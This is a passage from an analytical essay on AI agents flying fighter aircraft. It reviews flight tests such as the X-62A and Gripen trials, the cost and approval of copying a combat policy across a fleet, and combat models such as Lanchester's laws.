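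An experienced pilot can often tell when his information is unreliable, look for more, and take precautions until he has it. A policy that has always received its opponent's true position has had no reason to learn these skills. Browne and colleagues make the same point about programs that play chess and Go, which see the whole board and choose from a limited set of legal moves. They think the dogfight tests were closer to a video game than to a realistic tactical problem.

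Browne and colleagues also found that the Air Force had overstated what the X-62A could do. In a press release about Kendall's ride, the Air Force said that neither he nor the safety pilot had touched the controls during the entire flight. The AI was active only in certain parts of the flight, and it could not take off, fly to the test area, set up the dogfight, end it safely, return to base or land. When they asked the Air Force about the claim, its public affairs office corrected the release. The correction does not affect what happened in the dogfights.

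Some of their evidence comes from driverless cars. They describe a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry without braking or steering, though the lorry had been visible to the human eye for five seconds. They also write that companies such as Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous cars successfully. That claim was already hard to defend in 2025, when Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. But other road users rarely try to fool a car's sensors, so Waymo's success is weak evidence of how software would cope with an enemy who does.

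The objection concerns both detection and judgement. Browne and colleagues doubt that software can reliably find and identify aircraft with military sensors. Even software that labels every object it detects may not understand an incomplete or misleading picture, so an agent could be good at detection and still shoot at the wrong aircraft.

Human pilots make such mistakes too, and friendly fire apparently brought down the American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz. To be worth using, an AI pilot would need to make no more of these mistakes than people do, which is an easier standard to meet than perfect understanding. Nobody has published a comparison of AI and human error rates.

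### Intercepts with live sensors

The best evidence on detection comes from HAVE HEAT, a series of X-62A flights in April 2026. The jet carried a Legion Pod, a sensor that finds other aircraft by their heat. The pod tracked a real T-38 training jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position to attack. The agent did this 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data.

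New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that real sensor data are often noisy, ambiguous and incomplete. Heat sensors, for example, give a target's direction accurately but not its distance, because a faint source nearby can look like a strong one far away.

A jet can estimate the distance to a target by flying sideways and measuring how much the target's direction changes. If the jet moves 1 kilometre to the side, the direction of a stationary target 40 kilometres away shifts by about 1.4 degrees, and that of one 50 kilometres away by about 1.1 degrees. The difference is only 0.3 degrees, and a moving target makes the calculation harder. But this method lets the jet follow its target without switching on a radar that would reveal its presence.

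HAVE HEAT is therefore evidence against the complaint that these agents work only when the enemy sends them its position, though the conditions were easy. There was one target, and neither Lockheed nor the Air Force described it as fighting back, releasing decoys or trying to hide. They also did not say how many intercepts the agent attempted, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 27. The pod's software did part of the perceiving, which seems fair because human pilots use such pods too.

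The test also superseded a July 2026 remark by Valpiani, then head of AIR, DARPA's F-16 programme. He told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had received "perfect" information, and that all earlier American research had used some kind of simulation in place of what a human pilot experiences. HAVE HEAT had already taken place by then, but the Air Force did not announce it until August.

### The first VENOM flights

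Valpiani was explaining what would be new about AIR. Its F-16s carry added equipment called VENOM, which lets an agent use an ordinary F-16's sensors and communications without changes to the jet's core software. DARPA has put more than $132 million into AIR. Developing the equipment took just over three years, while agents trained in simulation.

Pilots began flight checks of the modified F-16s in June 2026, and an AI agent first took control a month later, according to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*. A test pilot took off on that flight, handed control to the software and took it back to land. Nobody reported an opponent or a mock fight. The flight checked that the equipment worked, and the demanding tests were still to come. DARPA quoted Valpiani as saying that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform,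 and how far people could trust it, in the confusion of real war.

### Missiles, safety limits and outside software

In another X-62A project, HAVE REMY, the Air Force and Lockheed used varied simulations to train AI agents to evade missiles. They chose the best agents for flight tests, which they announced in February 2026. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* reports that pilots flew the jet over California, gave the AI control from a tablet and stood by while it flew evasive manoeuvres.

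HAVE REMY can establish whether a real jet will follow the agent's violent manoeuvres as closely as the simulated one did. The missiles were simulated, so even a perfect success rate would not show how the agent would do against a real missile whose behaviour the designers had misjudged. The account gives no success rate.

HAVE HOLIDAYS ran alongside HAVE HEAT in April 2026 and produced no combat result. Engineers installed an agent from an outside supplier, tested stricter rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, and added chips for processing sensor data (Kohler 2026, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The work prepares the X-62A for a radar and modern data links, which would allow tests with more than one kind of sensor.

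### Jamming, deception and several opponents

None of the accounts of these flights mentions jamming, deliberate deception or more than one opponent. The runs in which Centaur lost its command-and-control data come closest to jamming. Losing a data link is one effect of jamming, but probably not the worst, because the agent can still fall back on its own sensors. If it receives false tracks instead, it may keep relying on them.

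In November 2026 Saab announced that its own AI agent, rather than Helsing's, had flown a Gripen E in scenarios beyond visual range. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* does not name an opponent or give a score. Saab may have tested its newest software against jamming on the ground.

NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, a Russian summary of a FlightGlobal article, adds that Saab tests its agents under difficult conditions, including interference, before installing them on an aircraft. It also reports that the agent practised suppressing enemy air defences. This second-hand account gives little detail, but more may come out soon. Saab expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*.

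In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI systems, and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

Fights between groups will add the difficulty of coordinating targets. In the last stage that AIR plans, with four aircraft on each side, each aircraft can choose among four targets, so a team can assign targets in 4⁴ = 256 ways, compared with one in a duel. Its members must also agree on an assignment, perhaps over radio links that the enemy is jamming. Learned teams have won larger fights in simulation, such as Selmonaj and colleagues' ten-against-ten contests, but the opposing aircraft in those contests picked their skills at random.

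Saab's Nilsson said in 2025 that later trials might set two Gripens with AI against two with human crews in a simulated environment.

A good test of judgement would give agents and human pilots the same flawed picture, with some false tracks and some friendly aircraft marked as enemies, and count how often each fires at the wrong target. AIR might eventually run a test like this. Its plans include electronic warfare, and Valpiani said that the flights would explore how agents cope with "uncertainty, deception and degradation". For now, Browne and colleagues seem too pessimistic about detection, but no published flight has tested their doubts about judgement.

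| Date | Test | Opponent | Information the AI had | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | AlphaDogfight, in a simulator | Experienced F-16 pilot | Perfect | AI won 5–0 |
| By October 2022 | Chinese small drones | Human flying by remote control | Data from on-board sensors or the ground | Human could not escape; stopped after about 90 seconds |
| December 2022 | X-62A, 12 flights | Simulated aircraft | Simulated enemy positions | No score |
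| 2023–24 | X-62A dogfights | Crewed F-16 | Data sent by the opponent | "Roughly an even fight" |
| May–June 2025 | Centaur on a Gripen E | Crewed Gripen D | Own sensors and an early-warning aircraft | "50/50" |
| Announced February 2026 | HAVE REMY on the X-62A | Simulated missiles | Simulated threat data | No success rate |
| April 2026 | HAVE HEAT on the X-62A | One T-38, as a target | Live infrared data | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
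| April 2026 | HAVE HOLIDAYS on the X-62A | None reported | Not stated | Outside agent installed, safety rules tested |
| July 2026 | VENOM F-16 | None reported | The jet's own systems | First flight under AI control |
| Announced November 2026 | Saab's own agent on a Gripen E | Not stated | Not stated | No score |

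## Putting one policy into many aircraft

Most of those flight tests put a learned policy into a single jet. To update a fleet with what was learned in a fight, an air force has to bring the recording home, retrain the policy, test it, load the new weights, make them work with each aircraft's controls, sensors and weapons, and get the new version approved for flight. Copying the file is easy compared with the other steps. The update cycle is the time from recording the fight to flying the improved policy across the fleet.

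### What a copy costs

A policy with 10 million weights of four bytes each would take up 40 megabytes, which a one-megabit-per-second link could deliver in a little over five minutes. Making the five-hundredth copy takes no more effort than making the second.

Training human pilots is far more expensive. Michael Mattock and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, estimated in 2019 that the US Air Force spends $5.6 million to train a basic F-16 pilot and $10.9 million to train one for the F-22. Even at the lower figure, training 500 pilots would cost $2.8 billion.

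The first copy is expensive, though. The Air Force requested about $1.37 billion for research and development on its CCAs in fiscal 2027, covering both aircraft and software, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). The Air Force also pays licence fees to the companies that supply the software. Under contracts announced in June 2026, a company receives the full fee only if its software proves useful to the people who fly with it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

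An air force can copy a skill for almost nothing, but it can use only as many copies as it has aircraft. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in September 2026 that a planned drone would cost about half as much as a CCA and a tenth as much as a fifth-generation fighter such as the F-35, according to AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032*. A CCA would therefore cost about a fifth as much as the fighter.

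### Where the time goes

Here is an invented time budget, in days, for one update. The fast case assumes a war, a defeat that engineers can explain, and a change that an existing approval covers. The slow case assumes a puzzling defeat and a change that needs new approval.

| Step | Fast update | Slow update |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the recording home | 0.25 | 2 |
| Work out what happened and correct the simulator | 2 | 21 |
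| Retrain the policy | 0.5 | 3 |
| Test in simulation and on ground equipment | 1 | 14 |
| Test in flight | 1 | 42 |
| Approve the new version | 0.25 | 56 |
| Load it and check each aircraft | 0.5 | 7 |
| Total | 5.5 | 145 |

The retraining figures are the least speculative, because Selmonaj and colleagues needed 10 to 30 hours per stage on one computer and Helsing talks of hours or less. The loading time in the fast case is consistent with an Air Force team's ability to update software on different aircraft in less than a day. The other numbers are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

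Retraining would be the bottleneck only if these guesses were very different. Even if it took no time, the fast update would still need five days. Diagnosis and testing take four of the 5.5 days in the fast case, and flight tests and approval take about two-thirds of the time in the slow one. Faster computers speed up retraining and simulated tests, but they do much less to resolve disagreements about why an aircraft was lost.

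Testing is slow because rare faults are hard to find. A policy that does something dangerous in one fight out of every 1,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 test fights without a fault (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But a simulator can run that many quickly. Sun measured BVR Sim, a free air combat simulator, at 104 times real time in one-against-one fights, so 3,000 ten-minute fights would take about five hours on one desktop computer.

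The X-62A flew 27 intercepts in eight flights during HAVE HEAT. At that rate, 3,000 intercepts would take almost 900 flights, so an air force in a hurry will do most of its testing in the simulator and use a few flights to check that the simulator is roughly right.

### Overnight changes on the X-62A

Part of the cycle can be fast. After AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, its team retrained them daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, according to The Washington Times (2024). By September 2023 the jet was flying against a crewed F-16.

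The team changed 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. These were changes to code rather than to learned weights, so engineers were evidently doing much more than training a model on new data. A mature system should need fewer such changes, because the connections between the policy and the aircraft would already work.

But the team had only one aircraft, kept its engineers beside it and faced no enemy. Kohler notes that flight testers had historically ruled out machine learning because it was high-risk and they had no independent way to control it. The X-62A's safety pilots provided that control, which makes it much easier to fly a day-old program. A CCA has no one on board to do this, so its engineers have to find more faults before take-off.

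### The older practice of updating threat data

Air forces already run something like an update cycle for electronic warfare, the contest of detecting, jamming and deceiving radars and radios. A fighter's warning receiver compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of known radars. If a signal is not in the library, the aircraft can bring back a recording of it. Analysts identify the radar, engineers add an entry and test it on the ground, and the air force sends the new library to its squadrons.

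The US Air Force has long had emergency procedures for issuing small changes to threat data within days, but a complete library of that data takes much longer. In the late 2010s the Pentagon's test office complained that a specialist laboratory took months to produce a new library for the F-35. The delay came from building and checking the data, not from recording signals or copying files.

A combat policy is in one respect harder to update than a radar database. Adding an entry for one radar should leave the other entries unchanged, but retraining adjusts weights that the policy uses in many situations, so engineers have to test far more than the behaviour they meant to change.

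Engineers could avoid some retraining by keeping facts about the enemy outside the policy's weights. For example, a policy could take the estimated range of the enemy's missile as an input and be trained with many different ranges. If India had flown such a policy in May 2025, its engineers could have corrected the PL-15's range by changing one number, without retraining. This would work for facts such as range, speed or radar frequency, but a new tactic that nobody had thought to describe with a number would still require retraining.

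### One program in different jets

The American CCA fleet will contain at least two kinds of jet, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril. If software worked on only one of them, spreading each lesson across the fleet would take twice as much work. To avoid this, the Air Force uses the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of technical rules for connecting mission software to an aircraft. The government owns these rules, so neither manufacturer can use proprietary connections to keep a competitor's software off its jet.

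A-GRA separates the mission software, which handles tactical work such as targeting and using weapons, from the software that flies the aircraft (FlightGlobal, 2026). For example, the mission software might command a turn to the east and a climb to 9,000 metres, and each jet's flight software would calculate how to move its control surfaces. The same command can then produce the right turn in two aircraft that handle differently.

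The Air Force tested this on the prototypes in February 2026. On the 12th, Sidekick, a program from RTX's subsidiary Collins Aerospace, flew on General Atomics' YFQ-42A. An operator on the ground sent it commands for more than four hours, and the jet followed them accurately, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). On the 24th, Shield AI's Hivemind flew on Anduril's YFQ-44A. Shield AI said it completed every planned test, including some initial operational behaviours.

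These flights show that one company's program can direct another company's jet, but they did not test fighting skill. Ryan Bunge of Collins told FlightGlobal that month that his team was still concentrating on flying and navigating, but was moving quickly towards tactics.

The two flights also used a different program in each jet, whereas copying a policy across a mixed fleet requires running the same program in both. Both companies say that their software can run on either jet. The Fury flight in which two companies' programs took turns came close, but it used only one jet. Hivemind has run on more than 15 types of aircraft, including the X-62A, though the versions sharing that name may not all have used the same weights.

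By October an F-22 pilot could give a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions in flight and leave its software to carry them out. ExecutiveGov reports that the jet performed dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. That demonstration also involved one CCA.

### The same weights in five fighters

Sun's BVR Sim tests copying more directly, though only in simulation. Its policy works much like mission software under A-GRA. Every 0.4 seconds, the policy chooses a change of heading, height and speed and decides whether to fire. A flight controller for each type of aircraft then turns the chosen changes into movements of the control surfaces and throttle.

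Sun trained one policy only on the F-16, froze its weights, and had it fight one-on-one in five aircraft, 960 times in each. Each aircraft had controller settings made for it in one set of fights and the F-16's settings in another. Sun also trained a second policy on all five aircraft. The opponent was always the same fixed, rule-based program.

The table gives the percentage of fights won. Rule A is a scripted program that serves as the baseline.

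| Aircraft | F-16 policy, own controller settings | F-16 policy, F-16 settings | Policy trained on all five, own settings | Rule A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 31.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 52.9 | 3.8 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 33.5 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 77.1 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 47.1 | 8.8 |
| Mean without the F-16 | 45.5 | 13.2 | 52.7 | 17.1 |

The F-16 policy won 45.5 per cent of its fights in the four aircraft it had never flown, against 17.1 per cent for Rule A, so much of its skill carried over. Without the F-22, its average falls to 34 per cent, well below the 53 per cent it won in the F-16. Rule A also did best in the F-22, which suggests that the policy's success there was partly due to the aircraft.

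In the F-22, the same weights won 80 per cent of fights with the right controller settings and none with the F-16's settings. An air force could copy a policy perfectly and still end up with a useless aircraft if the controller responded to commands in a way that didn't suit the policy.

Except in the F-22, training on all five types improved results in every aircraft, even the F-16. It might therefore be better to train one policy on all of a fleet's aircraft from the start than to copy one trained on a single type. However, Sun recovered only summary results from an older experiment, which do not show how much the scores would vary if he trained each policy again.

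Weapons and sensors are a harder problem than flight controls. The simulator chose the target and the weapon for the policy, and it left out most electronic warfare and communications. A real policy might have learned to fire at a distance that suits one missile, or to rely on a radar that detects enemies 100 kilometres away. In a jet with a weaker radar, it would receive messages in the same format but much later in the fight. A-GRA can standardise the message, but someone still has to retrain or at least retest the policy for the weaker radar.

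### The jets waiting for a policy

In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both CCAs, four months ahead of schedule. It would not disclose the contracts' value or how many of each jet it had ordered, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). It expects to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and wants at least 500 in service by 2032 and about 1,000 eventually.

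Anduril's first production FQ-44A left the assembly line in July. By mid-September, an FQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, the standard American long-range air-to-air missile. Military Times reports that the missile was inert and the target was simulated.

Funding delays could still slow the program. The fiscal 2027 request included $996.5 million to start buying CCAs, but Congress had still not approved it in September. A temporary measure kept spending largely at the previous year's level until 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*. Meink said that such uncertainty makes it harder for manufacturers to invest and expand production.

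The selection of software is behind the selection of aircraft. In February, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases, expected to choose both by the end of 2026. Under the June contracts, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI compete in the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force will choose a primary software supplier for the first group of CCAs by summer 2027. Until 2032 it can also license software from any of these three companies or from General Atomics, Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman.

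One primary program would simplify updates, because engineers would have one policy to retrain and test. It would also put any fault they missed into most of the fleet at once.

These numbers limit how suddenly copying could change the balance in the air. If an American company produced an excellent combat policy tomorrow, the Air Force would have very few CCAs to run it. Equipment like VENOM, which lets an agent fly an ordinary F-16, could in principle put the policy into existing fighters sooner, but the Air Force would have to fit and test it on each one. But if the 500 jets have arrived by 2032, an update could improve all of them without any new aircraft.

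### Who has to approve a change

The main Pentagon rules on this subject are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They require realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against enemies who adapt. The services must also test any changes they make after the first round of operational tests, so a retrained policy would need testing. An air force could meet part of the requirement by automatically rerunning a standard set of simulated fights.

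Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human help once activated, also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins. They need a second approval before entering service, from the same group but with one under secretary replaced by another.

A modified weapon has to go through both approvals again if it differs enough to fall outside what officials approved before. The directive lists the kinds of difference that count, including differences in the system's algorithms and in the enemy countermeasures it is expected to face. This is awkward for a fleet that learns from combat, because the updates an air force needs most urgently, those that respond to an enemy's new tactic, are more likely to require a new review. An update that makes a turn slightly smoother would presumably pass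 without one.

The Pentagon could shorten or avoid the delay in several ways. Officials could write the first approval broadly enough to cover regular retraining. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, so in a major war the 56 days in the slow budget might fall to a few hours. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. The Air Force describes its CCAs as semi-autonomous, so they may not need the review, provided they have no mode designed to let them choose targets themselves.

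These rules may not last. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. That deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had already written to the defense secretary, warning that a revision that shortens testing could lead to friendly fire and could let enemies trick hastily introduced weapons into causing an incident.

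Other Pentagon rules already favour speed. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 directs the department to connect operational testing to the automated systems that build and deliver software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. It also requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

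That works for ordinary code, which a programmer can read. If it also applies to new weights, the reviewer could probably do little with 10 million numbers except look at the test results. The requirement to keep a record of models, versions and important datasets may be more useful here, because engineers who find a fault can go back to the last version that lacked it.

### Lost links

Approval doesn't solve the problem of getting recordings home from a battle. A jet that survives can carry its recording back and collect the new weights on the ground. But jamming, or the radio silence that Byrnes described, can keep a destroyed jet's recording from reaching engineers, who most need to study those defeats.

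Jamming may take the jets out of the battle as well. Browne and colleagues report that Air Force leaders said in early 2023 that CCAs had to be able to operate on their own, but by late 2024 wanted them under tight control from nearby aircraft. The Secretary of the Air Force said then that a CCA would by default return to base if it lost contact. If one fighter pilot were directing four such jets, an enemy who jammed the links would remove four of the five aircraft without firing a missile, however good their policy was. Browne and colleagues point out that shooting down the pilot could have the same effect.

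The Air Force may have changed this default since 2024, and a better policy would give it a reason to do so. A CCA with permission to keep fighting alone would be much harder to send home. It would also be more likely to count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, in which case substantial changes to its algorithms would need senior approval.

An air force could get some of the benefit of learning during a battle without sending new weights to its jets. It could load each jet beforehand with several tested and approved policies, then send a short signal to switch between them. A message of a few bits can sometimes get through when a 40-megabyte file cannot. If notching failed against a new missile, for instance, every jet could switch to a policy that dives. Shield AI said that Hivemind handled "mid-mission updates" on its February flight. These were probably new orders, but an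 order to change policy could be sent the same way. The fleet would be limited to tactics that engineers had prepared before the fight, so a response to a truly new enemy tactic would still have to wait for the next update.

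## How much speed and copied skill change an air battle

An air force that copied good combat software to every jet would gain faster reactions and more even skill across the fleet. Fast reactions matter most at gun range, where aircraft now rarely fight. Skill matters more than fast reactions, but the number of aircraft that reach the battle and the missiles they carry limit its effect.

### A quarter of a second

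People take 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to a simple signal, as Byrnes noted, while a machine can make millions of corrections in that time. The value of this advantage depends on how far apart the aircraft are. On the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, two Iraqi MiG-21s flew head-on towards four American F/A-18s at a combined speed of 1,200 knots, or about 617 metres per second. At that speed, jets get 123 to 185 metres closer in one human reaction time. A fighter's gun is effective to about 500 metres, so a pilot who reacts a quarter of a second late loses almost a third of that range.

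In an attack from behind, the jets close more slowly and the delay mainly spoils the attacker's aim. After a quarter of a second, a target turning at 9 g (88 m/s²) can be 2.8 metres from where the attacker expected it (½ × 88 × 0.25² ≈ 2.8), which is enough for a shot to miss the fuselage. *Air Combat Past, Present and Future*, a briefing for RAND by Stillion and Perdue (2008), cites an American study done after the Korean War, which found that a Sabre had to fire 1,024 machine-gun rounds on average to destroy one MiG-15. Byrnes budgeted two cannon rounds per target for FQ-X. Cannon rounds are much more destructive than machine-gun rounds, but most of the reduction would have to come from better aim.

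But fast reactions can't shorten a round's flight time. At 1,000 metres per second, a round takes half a second to travel 500 metres, and in that time a 9-g target can move 11 metres off its predicted path. If the round is fired from 100 metres, the target can move less than half a metre. So FQ-X would have to get very close before it could rely on two rounds.

Pilots have more time in missile fights. A radar aircraft warned the F/A-18s when the MiGs were 28 kilometres away, which gave the pilots 45 seconds. Within 20 seconds, two of them had each destroyed a MiG. A quarter of a second is about 1 per cent of those 20 seconds. American pilots in the Gulf War first detected enemy aircraft on their own radars at an average distance of 78 kilometres, which two jets closing at 1,200 knots would take just over two minutes to cover.

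Reacting is only the last part of a decision, though. Suppose a pilot needs ten seconds to work out which radar contact is hostile and which one to attack. Jets closing at 1,200 knots cover six kilometres in that time, about a third of the average distance at which American pilots launched missiles in the Gulf War. A policy that could understand the situation at once would gain far more from that ability than from quick reflexes, but Browne and colleagues doubt that software has it.

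A policy could also keep a better lookout than a human pilot. A US Air Force study of 112 Vietnam War engagements found that 80 per cent of the crews shot down did not know an attack was coming, so faster reactions would not have saved them. A person sees distant objects sharply only in a narrow cone. A pilot searching a quarter of the horizon has about a 1 in 450 chance per glance of spotting a jet 13 kilometres away, and about a 1 in 5 chance at under 4 kilometres. Software connected to cameras on every side of the aircraft could watch the whole sky continuously.

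### What the airframe allows

A jet flying at 250 metres per second in a level 9-g turn changes direction by about 20 degrees a second, so it needs about nine seconds to reverse course, whether a person or a program is flying. A program that starts the turn a quarter of a second sooner gains only five degrees.

Designers could build a jet to turn harder if it carried no pilot who might black out. At 12 g and the same speed, it would reverse course in slightly under seven seconds. But Stillion (2015) points out in *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* that a structure built for 9-g turns must be three times as strong as one built for 3 g, which adds weight and cost. Copying a policy into an ordinary F-16 would not let it turn harder, because the aircraft's limits stay the same.

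Tight turns are also less useful than they were. Stillion compiled a database of 1,467 air victories claimed between 1965 and 2013. Of the 498 since the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, missiles account for 440 and guns for only 30. A jet combat aircraft last destroyed another with its gun in May 1988. Pilots exaggerate, and Stillion thinks the true total is probably less than half the number claimed, but exaggeration is unlikely to explain such a sharp shift from guns to missiles.

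He expects modern short-range fights to end with both aircraft destroyed, because pilots can now fire missiles at any enemy they can see, even one behind them. If so, an aircraft flown by a faster policy might shoot first and still be hit. But losing an uncrewed jet to destroy a modern fighter that costs about five times as much would be a good trade.

### How good the best pilots are

A few pilots score most of the victories. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Theory of aces*, examined the records of 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War, who were credited with 6,759 victories. The 392 aces, who had at least five each, were less than 14 per cent of the pilots but scored 75 per cent of the victories. More than half the pilots scored none.

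Luck also produces aces, so copying one into every cockpit might improve such a force less than it would seem. The Germans recorded 810 defeats (pilots killed, fatally wounded or captured), about 10.7 per cent of recorded fights. If every pilot had faced that same risk, each would have had about a 1 in 8,500 chance of winning 80 fights in a row. The chance that at least one of the 2,894 pilots would do it is 29 per cent, so Manfred von Richthofen's 80 victories do not prove that he was extraordinarily skilled.

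But pilots were not all equally good. About 25 per cent lost their first recorded fight, but only 7 per cent of those who reached a fifth fight lost it, and the rate later settled near 3 per cent. Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that each pilot's skill was fixed and that the weaker ones died early. On those assumptions, Richthofen's most likely risk of defeat was 2.5 per cent per fight, and about 27 per cent of pilots were at least as good.

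If the scores were pure luck, copying Richthofen would gain nothing, and the force would still win 8.3 fights for each defeat. With a 2.5 per cent risk for everyone, it would win 39 for each defeat (0.975 / 0.025), nearly five times as many. Neither number is a true exchange ratio, because German pilots sometimes shared victories, often fought weaker aircraft and could land in friendly territory when hit. But the comparison shows that copying can be valuable even if the top aces owed their scores to luck.

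Luck explains why Richthofen scored 80 victories while an equally good pilot might have scored five, but the average pilot was still less skilled than either. Most of the gain from copying would come from replacing weak pilots, and almost any pilot in the top quarter would be good enough to copy. An air force could find a good policy more easily than a good pilot, since it can test each policy in thousands of simulated fights.

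*Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning* (Millikam and Frick, 1970) reproduces part of an analyst named Weiss's work on German, French and American pilots from the two world wars. Weiss thought that the steep fall in losses over a pilot's first five decisive fights came more from the elimination of bad pilots than from learning. He concluded that most pilots were either very good or very poor.

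In Weiss's model, 10 per cent of new pilots are Hawks and the rest are Doves. Aircraft fight one against one. A Hawk always beats a Dove, two Hawks have even chances, and two Doves do not harm each other. If one side had only Hawks, it would at first win 95 of every 100 fights, a ratio of 19 to 1. The enemy's Doves would die faster than its Hawks, so the share of Hawks among its surviving pilots would gradually rise. Once that share reached about 18 per cent, the ratio would settle at 10 to 1, the figure Weiss gives.

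This is close to the best case for copying, and it depends on a model in which Doves never get lucky and the enemy has no copies of its own. Millikam and Frick called the evidence on learning inconclusive and thought that both learning and selection were probably at work. If veterans were good because they learned from combat, recordings of real fights might be very valuable to an air force with learned software. If they were good from the start, the air force could get most of the benefit before a war by training many policies and keeping the best.

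### Lanchester's laws

A policy that doubles each aircraft's effectiveness does not simply halve the losses. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out during the First World War how skill and numbers combine, and MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets out the derivation. Suppose one side has A aircraft, each of which destroys a enemies per minute, and the other has B aircraft, each of which destroys b. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing:

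dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives the square law:

aA² − bB² = constant

If each side starts with 100 aircraft and a is twice b, the constant is 2 × 100² − 100² = 10,000 (taking b as 1). When the weaker side has no aircraft left, 2A² = 10,000, so the better side still has about 71.

The linear law applies instead if the aircraft pair off. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) associates it with one-on-one fights in sequence. Spare aircraft wait their turn, so the better side destroys two enemies for each loss however many aircraft are present. Now aA − bB stays constant. It starts at 200 − 100 = 100, which leaves the better side with 50 aircraft.

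Under the square law, the more skilled side can lose its advantage when the enemy has more aircraft. The table shows what happens to 100 aircraft that are each twice as effective as the enemy's.

| Enemy aircraft | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Better side wins with 71 left | Better side wins with 50 left |
| 150 | Enemy wins with 50 left | Better side wins with 25 left |
| 200 | Enemy wins with 141 left | Both sides destroyed |

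Under the square law, an enemy can cancel a doubling of skill with 41 per cent more aircraft (√2 ≈ 1.41), but under the linear law it needs twice as many. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) likewise argues that a modest increase in numbers can offset soldiers' lack of expertise only under the square law.

A partly updated fleet gets part of the benefit. MacKay shows that a mixed force fights at its average effectiveness if the enemy hits each type in proportion to its numbers. If only half of the 100 aircraft had the better policy, the fleet's average effectiveness would be 1.5, and under the square law 58 aircraft would survive against 100 enemies.

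Tactics can matter as much as the policy. In MacKay's example, a force whose units are each three times as effective as the enemy's still loses when outnumbered two to one, since 3 × 1² is less than 2². But if it can split the enemy in half and fight the halves in turn, it wins with almost 60 per cent of its units left. A copied policy might help a force do this if it includes good teamwork.

### Which law fits the air

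*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the square law to direct-fire battles. Stillion and Perdue argue that the law suits modern long-range air combat better than almost any earlier kind of fighting, because networks and missiles let many aircraft take part at once.

Weiss found that in the Battle of Britain each side seemed to lose aircraft in proportion to the number it sent up, more or less regardless of how many enemies it met, which fits neither law. MacKay also reports an analysis of many past battles, which found that a side's losses depended more on its own numbers than on the enemy's. With the exponents from that analysis, the better side would have 37 aircraft left in the 100-against-100 battle. He adds that the best-fitting exponents vary so much between battles that such models are of little use for predicting a particular one.

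Several of Lanchester's assumptions do not hold in air combat. Aircraft do not all arrive together or fight to the last one, and they go home when fuel runs low. A surprise attack may succeed before the other side begins to fire. The equations also give each aircraft a constant kill rate, as if it had unlimited ammunition, and they do not account for a fault that disables every copy of the software at once.

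### Training and equipment in past wars

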